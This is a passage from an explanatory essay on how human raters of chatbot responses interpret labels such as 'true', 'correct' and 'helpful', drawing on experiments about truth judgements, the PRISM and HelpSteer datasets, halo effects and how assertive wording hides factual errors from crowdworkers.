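Everyone in this analysis had correctly answered a separate question about whether Tom was at the party, so the people who said that Maria's answer was true knew that he wasn't. They thought the question about her answer was about something other than whether he was there. The magazine article is therefore wrong to imply that they had given up on factual reality.

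Reuter and Brun's explanation is that "true" has both a correspondence meaning and a coherence meaning, and that mentioning Maria brings out the coherence meaning. Another explanation is that "true" has one meaning, but people can apply it from different points of view. Maria believes Tom is at the party and the reader knows he isn't, so people can call the claim that he is there true from her point of view and false from the reader's.

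Ricciardi and Reuter asked participants whether they had taken the speaker's perspective. Of those who answered "yes" to the question about truth, 76% said they had, compared with 16% of those who answered "no". This fits both the point-of-view explanation and the idea that "true" is ambiguous. Anyone who takes "true" to mean "fits what Maria knew" has to think about what Maria knew, and might well describe that as taking her perspective. Participants also answered this question after the one about truth, so they may have been trying to justify their first answer.

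The 3% doesn't show what people mean by "true" either, because two people could mean different things by the word and still give the same answer. The question "Is it true that Tom is at the party?" mentions no speaker, so readers can only compare the claim with the facts or with their own beliefs. They have just read that Tom isn't there, so both comparisons give "no". Reuter and Brun had already noticed this problem when they designed their study.

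Ricciardi and Reuter consider two further explanations. People might be stretching the word "true" out of kindness to a speaker who did nothing wrong, or they might be confusing it with "truthful". The wording of the questions gives the second explanation some support. "Honest" can describe Maria's answer or the way she spoke, but "Is it honest that Tom is at the party?" isn't English, and almost everybody said "no" when that question was asked with "true". People who answered "yes" also rated the speaker's honesty as more important, at 3.65 out of 5 on average, against 2.81 for those who answered "no".

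Reuter and Brun had tried to rule out this confusion by first asking some participants whether Maria had answered to the best of her knowledge. These participants could credit her with honesty there, so they should have had less reason to do it again when asked whether her answer was true. 51% of them called it true, compared with 71% of a group that wasn't asked the first question. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, but it suggests that honesty explains some of the "true" answers and leaves many unexplained.

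Reuter and Brun analysed the reasons that 31 people in the second group gave for answering "true". Six mentioned lying, deception or truthfulness. More referred to what Maria knew, as in "It was true based on the information she had at the time". The person who wrote that may have had a coherence meaning in mind or may have been taking Maria's point of view. Ricciardi and Reuter admit that nobody has a clear test for telling the two apart.

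For rating projects, the effect of the wording matters more than the reason for it. The question "Is this response correct?" resembles "Is Maria's answer true?", which divided people. A question about a specific claim, such as "Is it true that caffeine leaves the body within an hour?", resembles the version on which nearly everyone agreed. This comparison assumes that people treat a chatbot as they treat Maria, but the experiments used only human speakers. People may be less inclined to see things from a chatbot's point of view or to excuse it for an honest mistake.

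### Truth and what is appropriate to say

A statement is assertable if it would be appropriate to make. A true statement can be unassertable because it misleads people. "Alfred Hitchcock made two movies" is true according to standard theories of meaning, because anyone who made dozens of movies also made two. But it suggests that he made only two, so a helpful speaker wouldn't say it.

Douven and Krzyżanowska (2019), in *The Semantics-Pragmatics Interface*, tested whether ordinary people separate truth from assertability. They showed 290 people 24 sentences that were true by the standard theories but misleading. Three groups rated the sentences, each judging one quality: truth, believability or assertability. If people distinguished these qualities as theorists do, they should have called the sentences true but unassertable.

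| Type of sentence | Judged true | Judged believable | Judged assertable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understated numbers, such as the one about Hitchcock | 32% | 38% | 40% |
| Events in the wrong order, such as "Princess Diana died in a car accident and she divorced Prince Charles" | 77% | 77% | 80% |
| Weak quantities, such as "Some roses are flowers" | 59% | 62% | 53% |

People's answers depended heavily on the kind of sentence but hardly at all on which question they were asked. A second experiment, with 298 people and a seven-point scale, gave much the same result, except that people rated sentences like the one about roses as more believable than true. Douven and Krzyżanowska attributed this difference to chance. They concluded that ordinary people don't reliably distinguish truth from assertability.

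Most people didn't consistently read the sentences either literally or non-literally. Of the 95 people who judged truth in the first experiment, 38 called at least 70% of the sentences true, three called at least 70% false, and the other 54 were in between. A developer who knows how a rater judged one misleading sentence therefore may not be able to predict how the same rater will judge another.

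The conclusion may be too broad. Hardly anyone uses the word "assertable", and participants could have taken it as a formal way of saying "true". Each participant also saw only one of the three words. People asked in plain English whether the sentence about Hitchcock was true, and then whether it was misleading, might easily tell the difference.

Still, the experiments suggest how raters might treat a misleading response. "Caffeine stays in the body for an hour" is literally true, because caffeine stays for that hour and several more. If people treat it like the sentence about Hitchcock, most will call it false. That would suit a developer who wants to discourage misleading answers, but not one who wants to count only factual errors.

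A statement can also be inappropriate because the speaker doesn't have enough evidence for it, and people do seem to make the distinction in this case. Cremers, Fricke and Onea (2022), in *The importance of being earnest*, invented a dice game in which two women, Anna and Kate, roll to decide who will drive home from a party. Anna rolls first. Before Kate rolls, a friend, Sue, makes a statement about the outcome that is true if Anna wins. The chance that Sue is right is 87.5% if Anna rolls a total of 10 and 12.5% if she rolls 4.

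Because Kate's roll could go either way, Sue could be wrong with good evidence or right with hardly any. Each of the 1,069 people in the analysis learned the final result and answered one question about Sue. Answers to "Is Sue's statement true?" depended on who won the game, not on her evidence. Ratings of whether her statement was "natural" rose steadily with the strength of her evidence, while ratings of whether she was "justified" rose sharply only when Anna's roll had made the result certain.

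So people can separate truth from evidence, at least when the questions use familiar words. They did this fully when judging truth, but when judging whether Sue was justified, they were kinder to her if she turned out to be right. *The importance of being earnest* compares this to outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by its result. A rater judging whether a chatbot gave good reasons for its answer may likewise be more generous if the answer is right.

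### The speaker's motives

A speaker's motives can affect whether people call a statement true, as we would expect if "true" is partly about honesty. Oktar and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Handley-Miner and colleagues in which people knew exactly how accurate each statement was. They could still judge the same statement true or false depending on whether the source was trying to inform or deceive.

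Oktar and colleagues treat this as a question of whether to assert that something is true. Someone who knows that a deceptive statement is accurate might still avoid calling it true, because others could come away with a false belief or because they don't want to lend credibility to a dishonest source.

Raters could do the same with a chatbot. Suppose it accurately tells a user that an investment fund has had strong returns, but a rater suspects that it is trying to sell the fund. The rater may label the claim untrue, and a researcher who checks the figures will then think the rater made a mistake. A rater who thinks that a chatbot has no motives might label the same claim true. The experiment doesn't show which reaction is more common, because Oktar and colleagues' finding is about sources with intentions.

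### Whether "correct" means the same as "true"

HelpSteer's label is "correctness", so the experiments on "true" apply to it only if people use the two words the same way. There is much less evidence about "correct". Two of the studies already described tested the word directly, and their results differ.

Reuter and Brun wondered whether people who called Maria's answer about the Rolex true meant only that it was true for her, so they also tested "correct". A large collection of American English contains 171 examples of "true for you" but only 10 of "correct for you". When they asked whether Maria's answer was correct, 45% said yes, significantly fewer than the 71% who called it true in the comparison group.

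That gap probably exaggerates the difference between the words. The 71% was the highest figure Reuter and Brun obtained for the Rolex story. In their other groups, between 51% and 64% called Maria's answer true. The answer options also differed, with "true" or "false" in one case and "yes" or "no" in the other. Nearly half the participants called Maria's answer correct although there was no Rolex in the safe. Twelve of the people asked about "correct" gave reasons that appealed to what Maria knew, much like the reasons people gave for "true".

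In the dice game, by contrast, participants judged whether Sue was "correct" or "right" by the result of the game and ignored her evidence. Cremers and colleagues asked some participants "Was the answer correct?" and others "Is Sue right?" Both groups responded much like those asked whether her statement was true.

A difference between the two stories may explain this. Maria had put the watch in her own collection and had no reason to suspect a burglary, so she had every reason to be sure, but she was wrong. Sue's game had no such case, because she was right whenever her evidence was conclusive. Even with a good first roll, she was betting on Kate's dice, and people may not feel that they owe much to someone who loses a bet.

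In both studies, people treated "correct" somewhat like "true". But each participant judged only one of the words, so neither study can show that any one person uses them as synonyms. Ricciardi and Reuter call the findings on "correct" preliminary. HelpSteer's correctness score also covers completeness, which neither study tested.

### A response with a good source and a wrong fact

Suppose the student who can't sleep gives up on bed and asks a chatbot whether the university library is open until midnight tonight. The chatbot replies, "Yes, it's open until midnight," and links to the library's page of opening hours, which gives that closing time. But a pipe burst this afternoon, and the library closed at eight. A rater who works on the campus knows about the pipe. Whether the response counts as true depends on what the rater takes the word to mean:

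| What "true" means to the rater | What the rater considers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| It matches the facts | Whether the library is open | False |
| It fits the speaker's evidence | Whether the linked page says midnight | True |
| It fits the rater's own beliefs | What the rater knows about tonight | False |
| It reliably guides action | What happens to a student who goes there | False |
| It is honest | Whether the chatbot tried to mislead anyone | True, if a chatbot can be honest |
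| It was appropriate to say | Whether the page was good enough evidence | Probably true |

The fourth row is the pragmatist theory, which Oktar and colleagues list alongside correspondence and coherence. HelpSteer's instructions require the first reading, so the response should lose marks for correctness. But a rater who admires the chatbot for checking the official page could give the response full marks without being careless or misinformed.

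Suppose the rater has never heard about the pipe. They follow the link, see midnight on the page, and mark the response as correct. A rater who cares only about the facts would do the same, because the page is the best evidence either of them has. The readings lead to different ratings only when a rater knows something that is missing from the chatbot's source. In the experiments, participants always learned from the story that Jill had stayed away or that the watch was gone. Raters usually have to find such facts themselves, so the split among them is probably less visible than the split over Robert's answer.

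In specialist subjects, raters may be more likely to know both that a response is wrong and that it matches its source. For example, a doctor may see that a chatbot has faithfully reported an outdated guideline. If half of such raters excuse the chatbot, as half of Reuter and Brun's participants excused Robert, the ratings would partly reward accurate reporting of bad sources. Nobody has tested this with doctors and chatbots, and telling raters to judge responses by the facts might prevent it.

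In some rating tasks, such as OpenAI's summaries and Google's groundedness checks, raters are meant to judge a response against a source. If the student had asked for a summary of the library's page, "open until midnight" would have been correct even if the page was wrong. A rater who moves between such tasks and ordinary questions has to change standards each time, even if the label stays the same.

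The chatbot could have avoided most of the disagreement by writing, "The library's website says it's open until midnight." That sentence matches the facts, since the website does say so, and it fits the chatbot's evidence. The student also learns where the information comes from. But the student may still find the library locked, and a rater who judges a statement by what happens to people who rely on it could fairly mark the sentence down.

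## What raters count as helpful

The simplest way to learn what raters mean by "helpful" is to ask them before giving them a definition. In *Are Akpans Trick or Treat*, Sun, Hou and colleagues (2022) asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, for their own criteria for helpfulness. The workers then saw the researchers' definition and rated chatbot responses. The paper doesn't report the workers' criteria.

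### Asking raters directly

Sun and colleagues defined a helpful response as one that is relevant and coherent, useful (it moves the user's task forward) and informative (it adds something specific). After collecting the ratings, they offered workers a bonus for suggesting further criteria. About 94% of the replies added no new criteria, and the researchers concluded that their definition covered how workers decide.

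This is weak evidence, because the workers had already passed a quiz on the definition. They had studied 24 examples and answered at least 24 of 30 questions correctly. People who have just learned a definition to pass a test may struggle to think of what it leaves out.

The definition of a helpful response doesn't require accuracy, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check facts. In one example marked as helpful, GPT-3 and ChatGPT give different frequencies for the same radio transmitter in Luxembourg, so at least one of them is probably wrong. Presumably few workers proposed accuracy as a missing criterion, even though they were offered a bonus, perhaps because they assumed that a false answer can't be useful.

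Other researchers have asked people to explain different kinds of judgements. For *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023), crowdworkers shared their screens and talked through their decisions about hate speech labels for about 45 minutes. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes people thinking aloud while they used ChatGPT to answer factual questions. Explanations, sources and inconsistencies seemed to affect how much they relied on it. These users needed a right answer, which may matter less to a paid rater.

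In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), people explained in their own words why they preferred one chatbot apology to another. Just over half of those who chose one style, apparently the explanatory one, said they appreciated getting an explanation. Only 7.5% mentioned that the apology was concise, and 4.5% that it was detailed.

*From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) describes a task closer to a rating job. Six people compared answers to coding questions on behalf of an imaginary user, with instructions to ignore correctness. They judged seven qualities, including clarity, tone and how well the answer fitted the user's way of working. But the researchers chose those qualities and didn't collect comments, so the study doesn't show which qualities raters would have thought of on their own.

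### What people reward

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares what people say they want with the responses they rate highly. It uses PRISM, a public dataset that other researchers collected from crowdworkers in late 2023. The workers first used sliders from 0 to 100 to show how important various qualities of an AI's responses were to them. Most then had about six conversations with AI models. Up to four models answered the opening message of each conversation, and the participant scored each response from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 1,396 people living in 35 countries and 29,347 responses from 21 models.

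Helpfulness had the highest average importance, at 89.6, just ahead of factuality at 88.7. Reflecting the user's own values came last of the seven qualities in the analysis, at 54.2. For helpfulness, participants used a slider to rate how important it was that an AI "produces responses that are helpful and relevant to my requests". People who want information, comfort or practical steps could all set this slider to 95.

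Chen and colleagues then looked for text features associated with higher scores. They compared responses to the same message, adjusting for which model wrote each response and where it appeared on the screen. The table shows the difference in score, in points, associated with an increase of one standard deviation in each feature, which is roughly the typical difference between two responses to the same message.

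| Feature of the response | Change in score | Related slider |
|---|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 | None |
| Similarity in meaning to the user's message | +3.69 | Helpfulness |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 | None |
| Freedom from cut-off or repeated text | +1.58 | Fluency |
| Phrases urging caution | +0.05 | Safety |
| Numbers and names per 100 words | −0.51 | Factuality |
| Refusals and phrases such as "as an AI" | −2.14 | None |

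Length mattered most, although none of the sliders covered it. People may have preferred longer responses because they contained more useful material. Half the responses in PRISM had 57 words or fewer, and a length limit cut off about 13% mid-sentence, so a longer response was seldom long-winded. Length mattered more when the user's message was long or the topic was controversial.

Participants tended to rate their favourite response as more helpful when it had more lists and headings than the other responses, and as more factual and informative when it was longer. These associations were weak, at 0.07 and 0.09 on a scale where 1 is roughly a perfect match. Refusals and disclaimers were associated with lower helpfulness ratings.

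### Three ways to measure helpfulness

If the sliders are a good guide to what people want, those who care most about helpfulness should reward it most. But almost everybody put helpfulness near the top of the scale, so Chen and colleagues measured relative priorities by comparing each person's score for a quality with that person's average. Someone who gave helpfulness 95 and most other qualities about 60 has a high relative priority for helpfulness. The researchers left out 33 people who had no relative priorities because they gave every quality the same score.

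They also needed to know how helpful each response was, and they measured this and the other six qualities in three ways:

- **Text proxy:** one feature computed from the text. For helpfulness, it was similarity in meaning to the user's message.
- **Fitted combination:** a weighted sum of twelve text features. The weights reflected how well each feature predicted participants' ratings of the quality.
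- **Model profile:** the average rating that other participants gave the model for that quality. Every response from the same model got the same figure.

The text proxies are crude. A chatbot could earn a high helpfulness score by telling the sleepless student, "It sounds as if you have an exam tomorrow and can't sleep." The proxy for factuality counts numbers and capitalised words, so a false statement containing a number scores as high as a true one.

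The analysis models the points a quality adds to a response's score as *b* + *g* × priority. *b* is the number of points the quality adds for a rater with an average priority for it, and *g* is how many more it adds for a rater whose priority is one standard deviation higher. If *g* is zero for helpfulness, people who say they care about helpfulness reward it no more than anyone else. The table gives the estimates of *g*, with standard errors in brackets. An estimate is clearly above zero if it is at least about twice its standard error.

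| Measure | Average of seven qualities, each measure tested alone | Average of seven qualities, all measures tested together | Helpfulness, all measures tested together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text proxy | 0.08 | 0.00 (0.09) | 0.40 (0.31) |
| Fitted combination | 0.42 | 0.33 (0.14) | 0.39 (0.35) |
| Model profile | 0.93 | 0.85 (0.23) | 1.50 (0.39) |

People who said a quality mattered to them favoured responses from models that other people considered strong on it, but on average they didn't favour responses that scored higher on the text proxy for it. Helpfulness is a partial exception. In an analysis that used only text proxies, people who gave helpfulness a high priority rewarded similarity to their message more, by 0.69 points. That result was not statistically significant after a correction for testing seven qualities at once, though a version using the raw slider scores was.

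Helpfulness has the highest figure of the seven qualities, 1.50. If people had meant completely different things by "helpful", other participants' opinions of a model should have been little help in predicting whether someone who wanted helpfulness would like it. So the word seems to have some shared meaning. That meaning could be quite basic, such as answering the question instead of refusing, and people could still disagree about whether the student needs facts or comfort.

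The effect is also small. In a typical conversation, 52 points separated the highest score from the lowest. A statistical model that ignored individual differences could predict with 65.8% accuracy which of two responses a person would score higher. Chen and colleagues tried four ways of adding people's stated priorities to such models, and none clearly improved the predictions.

### Why stated priorities and ratings differ

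Poor self-knowledge can't fully explain the mismatches between people's priorities and their ratings. If people didn't know what they valued in a response, their priorities should have failed to match their ratings on every measure, but they matched the model profiles.

Poor text proxies explain more of the gap between what people say they want and what their choices appear to show. Similarity to the user's message, the proxy for helpfulness, had almost no association (0.01) with how helpful people found their favourite response, after controlling for other features. A person could therefore know they wanted helpful answers without preferring ones that resembled their message. Only two of the seven proxies, those for fluency and for covering several viewpoints, clearly tracked the quality they were supposed to measure.

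The match with model profiles might still reflect a general impression of quality, because models that people rated highly for one quality usually did well on the others too. The average correlation between profiles was 0.92. To test this, Chen and colleagues mismatched priorities and profiles, such as by pairing one quality's priority with the models' profiles for another, and the average of *g* fell from 0.93 to −0.06. When they instead removed each model's overall quality from the profiles, the average stayed above zero, at 0.29. People who cared about a particular quality were therefore responding to something more specific than a model's overall quality.

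Profiles also had the advantage of averaging many people's ratings. Two halves of the participants produced similar helpfulness profiles, with a correlation of 0.74. The fitted combination for helpfulness had a correlation of only 0.07 with the ratings of people whose data weren't used to fit it. A better measure of the text might match people's priorities as well as the profiles did. The gap between profiles and fitted combinations could also be due to chance, but the gap between profiles and text proxies was too large to be explained that way.

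What a person counts as helpful may also change with the request, in which case one slider can't represent it. The same person may want a long answer about a controversial topic and a short one about a recipe. The changing importance of length in PRISM supports this explanation.

### Specific requests

In comments on particular conversations, about 24% of participants asked at least once for a longer or more detailed response, and 7% asked for a shorter one. Participants who asked for shorter responses in their other conversations rewarded length less, and those who asked for longer ones rewarded it more. This held even when Chen and colleagues used only comments from earlier conversations. Participants' relative priorities for the seven qualities added no detectable information about how much they rewarded length.

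The program that searched the comments for such requests missed about four in five of them, especially indirect ones such as asking for more examples. It is also puzzling that a person's comments about a conversation had no detectable relationship with how much they rewarded length in that conversation. Each conversation had at most four opening responses to compare, so the estimate for a single conversation may have been too rough to reveal a relationship.

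People also seemed to differ in how much they liked longer responses. If those differences follow a bell curve, the estimates imply that about one person in eleven preferred shorter responses overall, but six conversations were too few to identify those people reliably. A developer who wants to know whether someone likes short answers would probably learn more by asking about length than about how much they value helpfulness.

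### Reasons and causes

PRISM participants also rated how far each quality explained their choice of favourite. Their reasons closely matched their opinions of the response. If they found it especially helpful, for example, they tended to say they chose it for its helpfulness. The reasons had very little to do with measurable features such as length. Participants gave their opinions and reasons at the same time, in similar words, which probably made the match look closer than it was.

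A rater who says "I chose it because it was helpful" is describing an impression. The rater may be sincere and still not mention that a tidy list helped create it.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often can't observe what causes their judgements. When asked for a reason, they pick a cause that seems plausible. They are right if the real cause was both noticeable and plausible, and wrong otherwise.

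One experiment in their review, by Bem and McConnell, had people write essays against their own opinions. Those who felt they had chosen freely to do so moved towards the view in the essay. When the researchers asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion. They hadn't noticed the change, so they could hardly have explained it.

By this argument, a rater who chose the curt response to the student might say it contained more facts, because facts are a respectable reason to call something helpful. The rater might not mention the response's layout, even if it influenced them, because layout seems like a poor reason.

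More recent experiments suggest that people can know their reasons quite well. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked people to make 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch. The options varied on nine attributes, such as a home's size or a film's plot. Participants then reported how much each attribute had influenced them, and the researchers compared these reports with estimates based on their choices.

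The correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. About half the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which made their task easier, but the correlations were only slightly lower when these people were excluded. Observers who saw all the choices and could earn money for guessing correctly were less accurate than the choosers. The choosers therefore seem to have known something they couldn't have worked out just by looking back at their choices.

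Morris and colleagues listed the nine attributes for their participants, first in the choices and then in the questions. A rater comparing two chatbot responses gets no such list and has to infer from the text whether a response is helpful. If asked for a reason, the rater may not think of length. Raters might explain their choices accurately if researchers asked about length, layout and facts separately, but the experiments with homes and films don't test that.

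### How raters read

For *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) asked 300 people to choose the more helpful response in each of ten pairs. The study used 1,000 pairs from the helpfulness data that Anthropic released in 2022, and three people judged each pair. The software blurred the text until participants moved the mouse over it, so it could record which words they read and for how long.

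Participants reread something in 54% of trials, returning to the response they eventually chose 38.4% of the time and the one they rejected 25.4% of the time. They also skipped more words in the rejected response, and in both responses most of the skipped words were near the end. They often seem to have decided partway through and then checked the response they preferred.

A rater may therefore miss a false claim in the last sentence that would have led them to call the response unhelpful. The blur probably exaggerates this problem, since some participants complained that using the mouse slowed them down. Incomplete reading may also help explain why length matters, because a rater can see that a response is long without reading all of it, but this is a guess that the study didn't test.

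Agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25, and participants matched the original Anthropic choice 59% of the time. People who reread a section were more likely to agree with others, while those who went back and forth between the two responses were less likely to. Going back and forth may mean that a rater can't decide, but it doesn't show whether the rater is unsure what "helpful" means or finds the two responses equally good.

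The reasons participants gave don't settle this either. They had to pick from "more helpful", "more accurate", "more concise", "less harmful" and "other". Since their task was to choose the more helpful response, giving "more helpful" as the reason only repeats the choice.

In one example, a user asks for interesting flavourings to mix into beef patties. One response suggests a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix, and the other says that the most interesting thing about mayonnaise is its use as a weapon. A participant spent a long time on the weapon remark and chose that response. The recording shows what caught the participant's attention, but not whether they misread the task, enjoyed the joke or thought mayonnaise was a helpful suggestion.

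### Plans that look helpful and plans that help

All these studies asked people to judge responses without finding out whether the advice worked. A response can seem helpful and turn out to be useless, or the reverse. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) compared how helpful responses seemed with how helpful they turned out to be.

In one study, 126 people chose from 300 mathematics and trivia questions that took several steps to solve. For each question, language models had written two plans that explained how to find the answer without giving it away. Participants picked the plan they thought would help them answer more quickly or accurately. The software then gave them one of the two at random, regardless of their choice. They followed it one step at a time, with a calculator for mathematics or a search tool for trivia, and had three minutes to answer.

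This produced 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts to use a plan. A skilled person may succeed with a bad plan, so Balepur and colleagues used a method from educational testing to decide which plan had helped more, rather than simply comparing success rates. The method estimates each person's skill and the difficulty of each question with each plan. The chance of a correct first answer depends on the difference between skill and difficulty, and a correct answer counts for more if it comes quickly. They counted the plan with the lower estimated difficulty as more helpful.

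The plan that most people preferred was also the more helpful one for 52.0% of the mathematics questions and 55.7% of the trivia questions. Guessing would give 50%. Judging from the percentages, there were about 150 questions of each type, too few for either figure to be clearly better than chance. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, did about as well at predicting which plan would help people more, with 58.7% and 56.3%.

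These figures may understate how well people judged the plans. On average, only about seven people used each plan, so the researchers must sometimes have identified the wrong plan as more helpful, and even a perfect judge would have scored below 100%. But the difference between plans wasn't all noise. In trivia, the plan that worked better for an AI agent also worked better for people 62.7% of the time.

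A second test avoids most of this problem. Because the software assigned plans at random, Balepur and colleagues could compare people who got the plan they wanted with people who got the other one. The two groups rarely differed in speed or accuracy, so it is also unlikely that people were choosing plans that suited them but not the average user.

Familiar methods seem to have misled some participants. In one question, participants had to work out how many three-point shots a basketball player made per game, given that the player scored 345 points in 15 games, with four free throws and five two-point shots in each. One plan worked with totals for all 15 games and divided at the end. The other started with the 23 points scored per game, subtracted 4 for free throws and 10 for two-point shots, and divided the remaining 9 by 3. Both plans were correct, but the second used smaller numbers. Most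 people preferred the first, but only 30% of those who used it got the answer right first time, while everyone who used the second did.

People also preferred plans with fewer steps, although the number of steps didn't predict which mathematics plans helped. But in PRISM, longer responses got higher scores. Raters' preference for length may depend on what they will have to do with the text, since every extra step in a plan is more work.

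Correct steps weren't enough to make a plan helpful. Balepur and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts with the least helpful plans and found that most failed because a person or AI agent carried out a correct step badly. A rater who checked every step for errors would have missed this problem.

These participants knew what "helpful" meant, because the researchers had told them to look for the plan that would make them faster or more accurate, but they still chose badly. Raters can learn from a clear definition what they should judge, but not how a plan will work in practice. Most raters are in a worse position, because they judge help meant for someone else and never try it themselves.

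Raters can judge some kinds of help better than others. If a student who can't sleep wants comfort, a kind message may give most of that comfort as soon as the student reads it, and a rater who imagines being in the same position can judge it reasonably well. If the student wants advice on falling asleep, neither the student nor the rater will know whether it works until the student tries it.

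## How ratings of separate qualities influence one another

HelpSteer's raters gave every response five scores, one for each label. A rater who followed the definitions exactly could give a muddled but accurate answer a low score for coherence and a high one for correctness. But the same rater gives all five scores, and their opinion of the whole response may affect each one.

### One impression in several scores

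In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike noticed that people who rate others tend to think of a person as good or inferior in general, and that this feeling affects their ratings of separate qualities. Psychologists call this the halo effect. It can lower ratings as well as raise them, as when one spelling mistake makes a whole job application look careless.

Suppose a rater likes the warm response to the student who can't sleep before an exam. The response contains hardly any facts to check, so the rater gives it a 4 for correctness because it seems like a good answer. Another rater finds the curt response rude and gives it a 2 for correctness without checking its claims about caffeine. Both scores reflect how much the rater liked the response. If every score worked like that, the dataset's five ratings of each response would all measure the same thing.

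*The human-authorship halo* (2025), a study of how people and AI models judge literary style, gives an example of an impression spreading in this way. The researchers labelled texts "Human-authored" or "AI-authored", then swapped the labels. Judgements on most criteria, including voice and fit with the genre, favoured whichever text had the human label. The texts hadn't changed, so the labels must have caused the difference. The labels had less effect on judgements of clarity and coherence.

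### What a correlation of 0.94 could mean

The HelpSteer researchers reported how closely each score followed the helpfulness score, though they didn't run an experiment like that. A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that knowing one doesn't help predict the other with a straight line. The table uses figures from *HelpSteer2*. The spread is the standard deviation, in points on the scale from 0 to 4.

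| Label | Correlation with helpfulness, first dataset | Correlation with helpfulness, second dataset | Spread, first dataset | Spread, second dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.27 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.70 |

Correctness and helpfulness scores in the second dataset had a correlation of 0.94, so someone who knew only a response's correctness score could usually predict its helpfulness score to within about 0.4 points. *HelpSteer2* suggests that factual accuracy mattered more to raters once nearly all the responses were coherent. If so, raters judge helpfulness partly by correctness and won't rate a response very helpful if it contains a false claim.

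The halo effect would also produce this correlation between helpfulness and correctness scores, because raters who liked a response would score it highly on both. The overlap between the definitions would too, because correctness includes completeness. A response that leaves out half of what the user wanted loses marks under both labels, even if the rater judges each one separately. The raters may also have judged accurately, because a stronger model gets fewer facts wrong and understands requests better, which makes its answers both more correct and more helpful.

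We can't tell from the correlation which explanation is right, and several may be true at once. To find out, an experimenter would have to change one quality and leave the others alone, for instance by making the curt response friendlier without changing its facts. If raters then gave it a higher correctness score, they would be showing a halo effect.

Comparing two groups of raters can help test whether scores for separate qualities move together only because good texts are good in every way. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) used 1,600 news summaries that both crowdworkers and experts had scored for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The crowdworkers scored the four qualities almost interchangeably, while the experts separated them. Both groups read the same summaries, so the crowdworkers' scores can't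 have moved together only because the qualities did. HelpSteer's raters had more training than typical crowdworkers, and nobody has published a similar comparison for them.

### Why the correlations changed

The changes in the table may partly reflect how the scores were collected and processed, rather than raters caring more about correctness and less about coherence. One person scored each response in the first dataset. In the second, at least three people did, and the researchers averaged the three most similar sets of scores and dropped responses if even those raters disagreed widely about helpfulness. Averaging cancels out many careless errors, so a real relationship between two scores looks stronger. It also cancels out one rater's personal liking for a response, but not an impression that most raters share.

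Responses in the second dataset also varied more in correctness, which tends to raise the correlation between correctness and helpfulness. This greater variation alone would have raised the correlation from 0.85 to about 0.90, roughly half of the actual rise.

Coherence had the opposite problem. Its average score rose to 3.64 out of 4, so most responses had little room to differ. Such a narrow range can weaken the correlation between coherence and helpfulness even if raters care a great deal about coherence. Although the correlation fell, the figures in the table imply that a response one point more coherent than another was on average 0.81 points more helpful in the first dataset and 0.97 points more helpful in the second. Raters also agreed much less about coherence than about helpfulness, with a weighted kappa of 0.43 against 0.79 in the final data, and noise in scores weakens their correlation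 with other ratings.

A narrower spread can't explain most of the change for verbosity. One extra point of verbosity went with 0.27 extra points of helpfulness in the first dataset and 0.10 in the second. Raters may have stopped rewarding length, as *HelpSteer2* suggests. Another possible reason is that the average response in the second dataset was three times as long, at about 1,500 characters, and a few more words probably add less to a long answer than to a short one. This might also explain why length mattered so much in PRISM, where most responses were short.

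### The right answer to the wrong question

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, came closer to changing one quality at a time. They had crowdworkers mark ten kinds of error in news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. They sometimes secretly substituted a response that the same model had written for a different request.

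A response paired with the wrong request is irrelevant, but its facts are no less accurate. Hosking and colleagues told crowdworkers to judge factual errors "regardless of what the request said" and to judge each kind of error separately. The crowdworkers still marked these responses down for factual errors and self-contradiction as well as for relevance, but not for repetition or formatting. The researchers suspect that crowdworkers formed a bad first impression and then expected to find errors.

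Some crowdworkers may instead have understood "factually incorrect" to include answers that don't fit the question. They could then have applied the label to "Preheat the oven" as an answer to "How do I change a tyre?", even if it is the correct first step of a recipe. This different understanding of the label would produce the same result without any halo effect. The finding for self-contradiction is harder to explain in this way, because a recipe doesn't contradict itself by being irrelevant to the question.

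Asking about errors also affected the overall scores. Some crowdworkers rated each response from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they liked, and others did the same after checking it for the listed errors. The second group's scores followed the errors more closely. HelpSteer's raters had to score both correctness and helpfulness, so they may similarly have given correctness more weight than if they had been asked only about helpfulness.

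### Assertive answers and missed errors

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to vary how assertive and complex the models' responses were. One instruction told the models to sound uncertain, as if unfamiliar with the topic, and another told them to sound authoritative and persuasive. A third asked for the simple language an adult might use with a child, and a fourth asked for long words and technical terms. The models also wrote some responses without any of these instructions. Separate groups of crowdworkers scored the 1,500 responses for overall quality, marked their errors, or rated how assertive and complex they were.

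Changing a model's tone might also change how many mistakes it makes, so the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 responses themselves. The table shows the share of responses that each group judged to contain a factual error. It leaves out refusals, which were common when the model had to sound uncertain.

| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
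| Sound uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Sound assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

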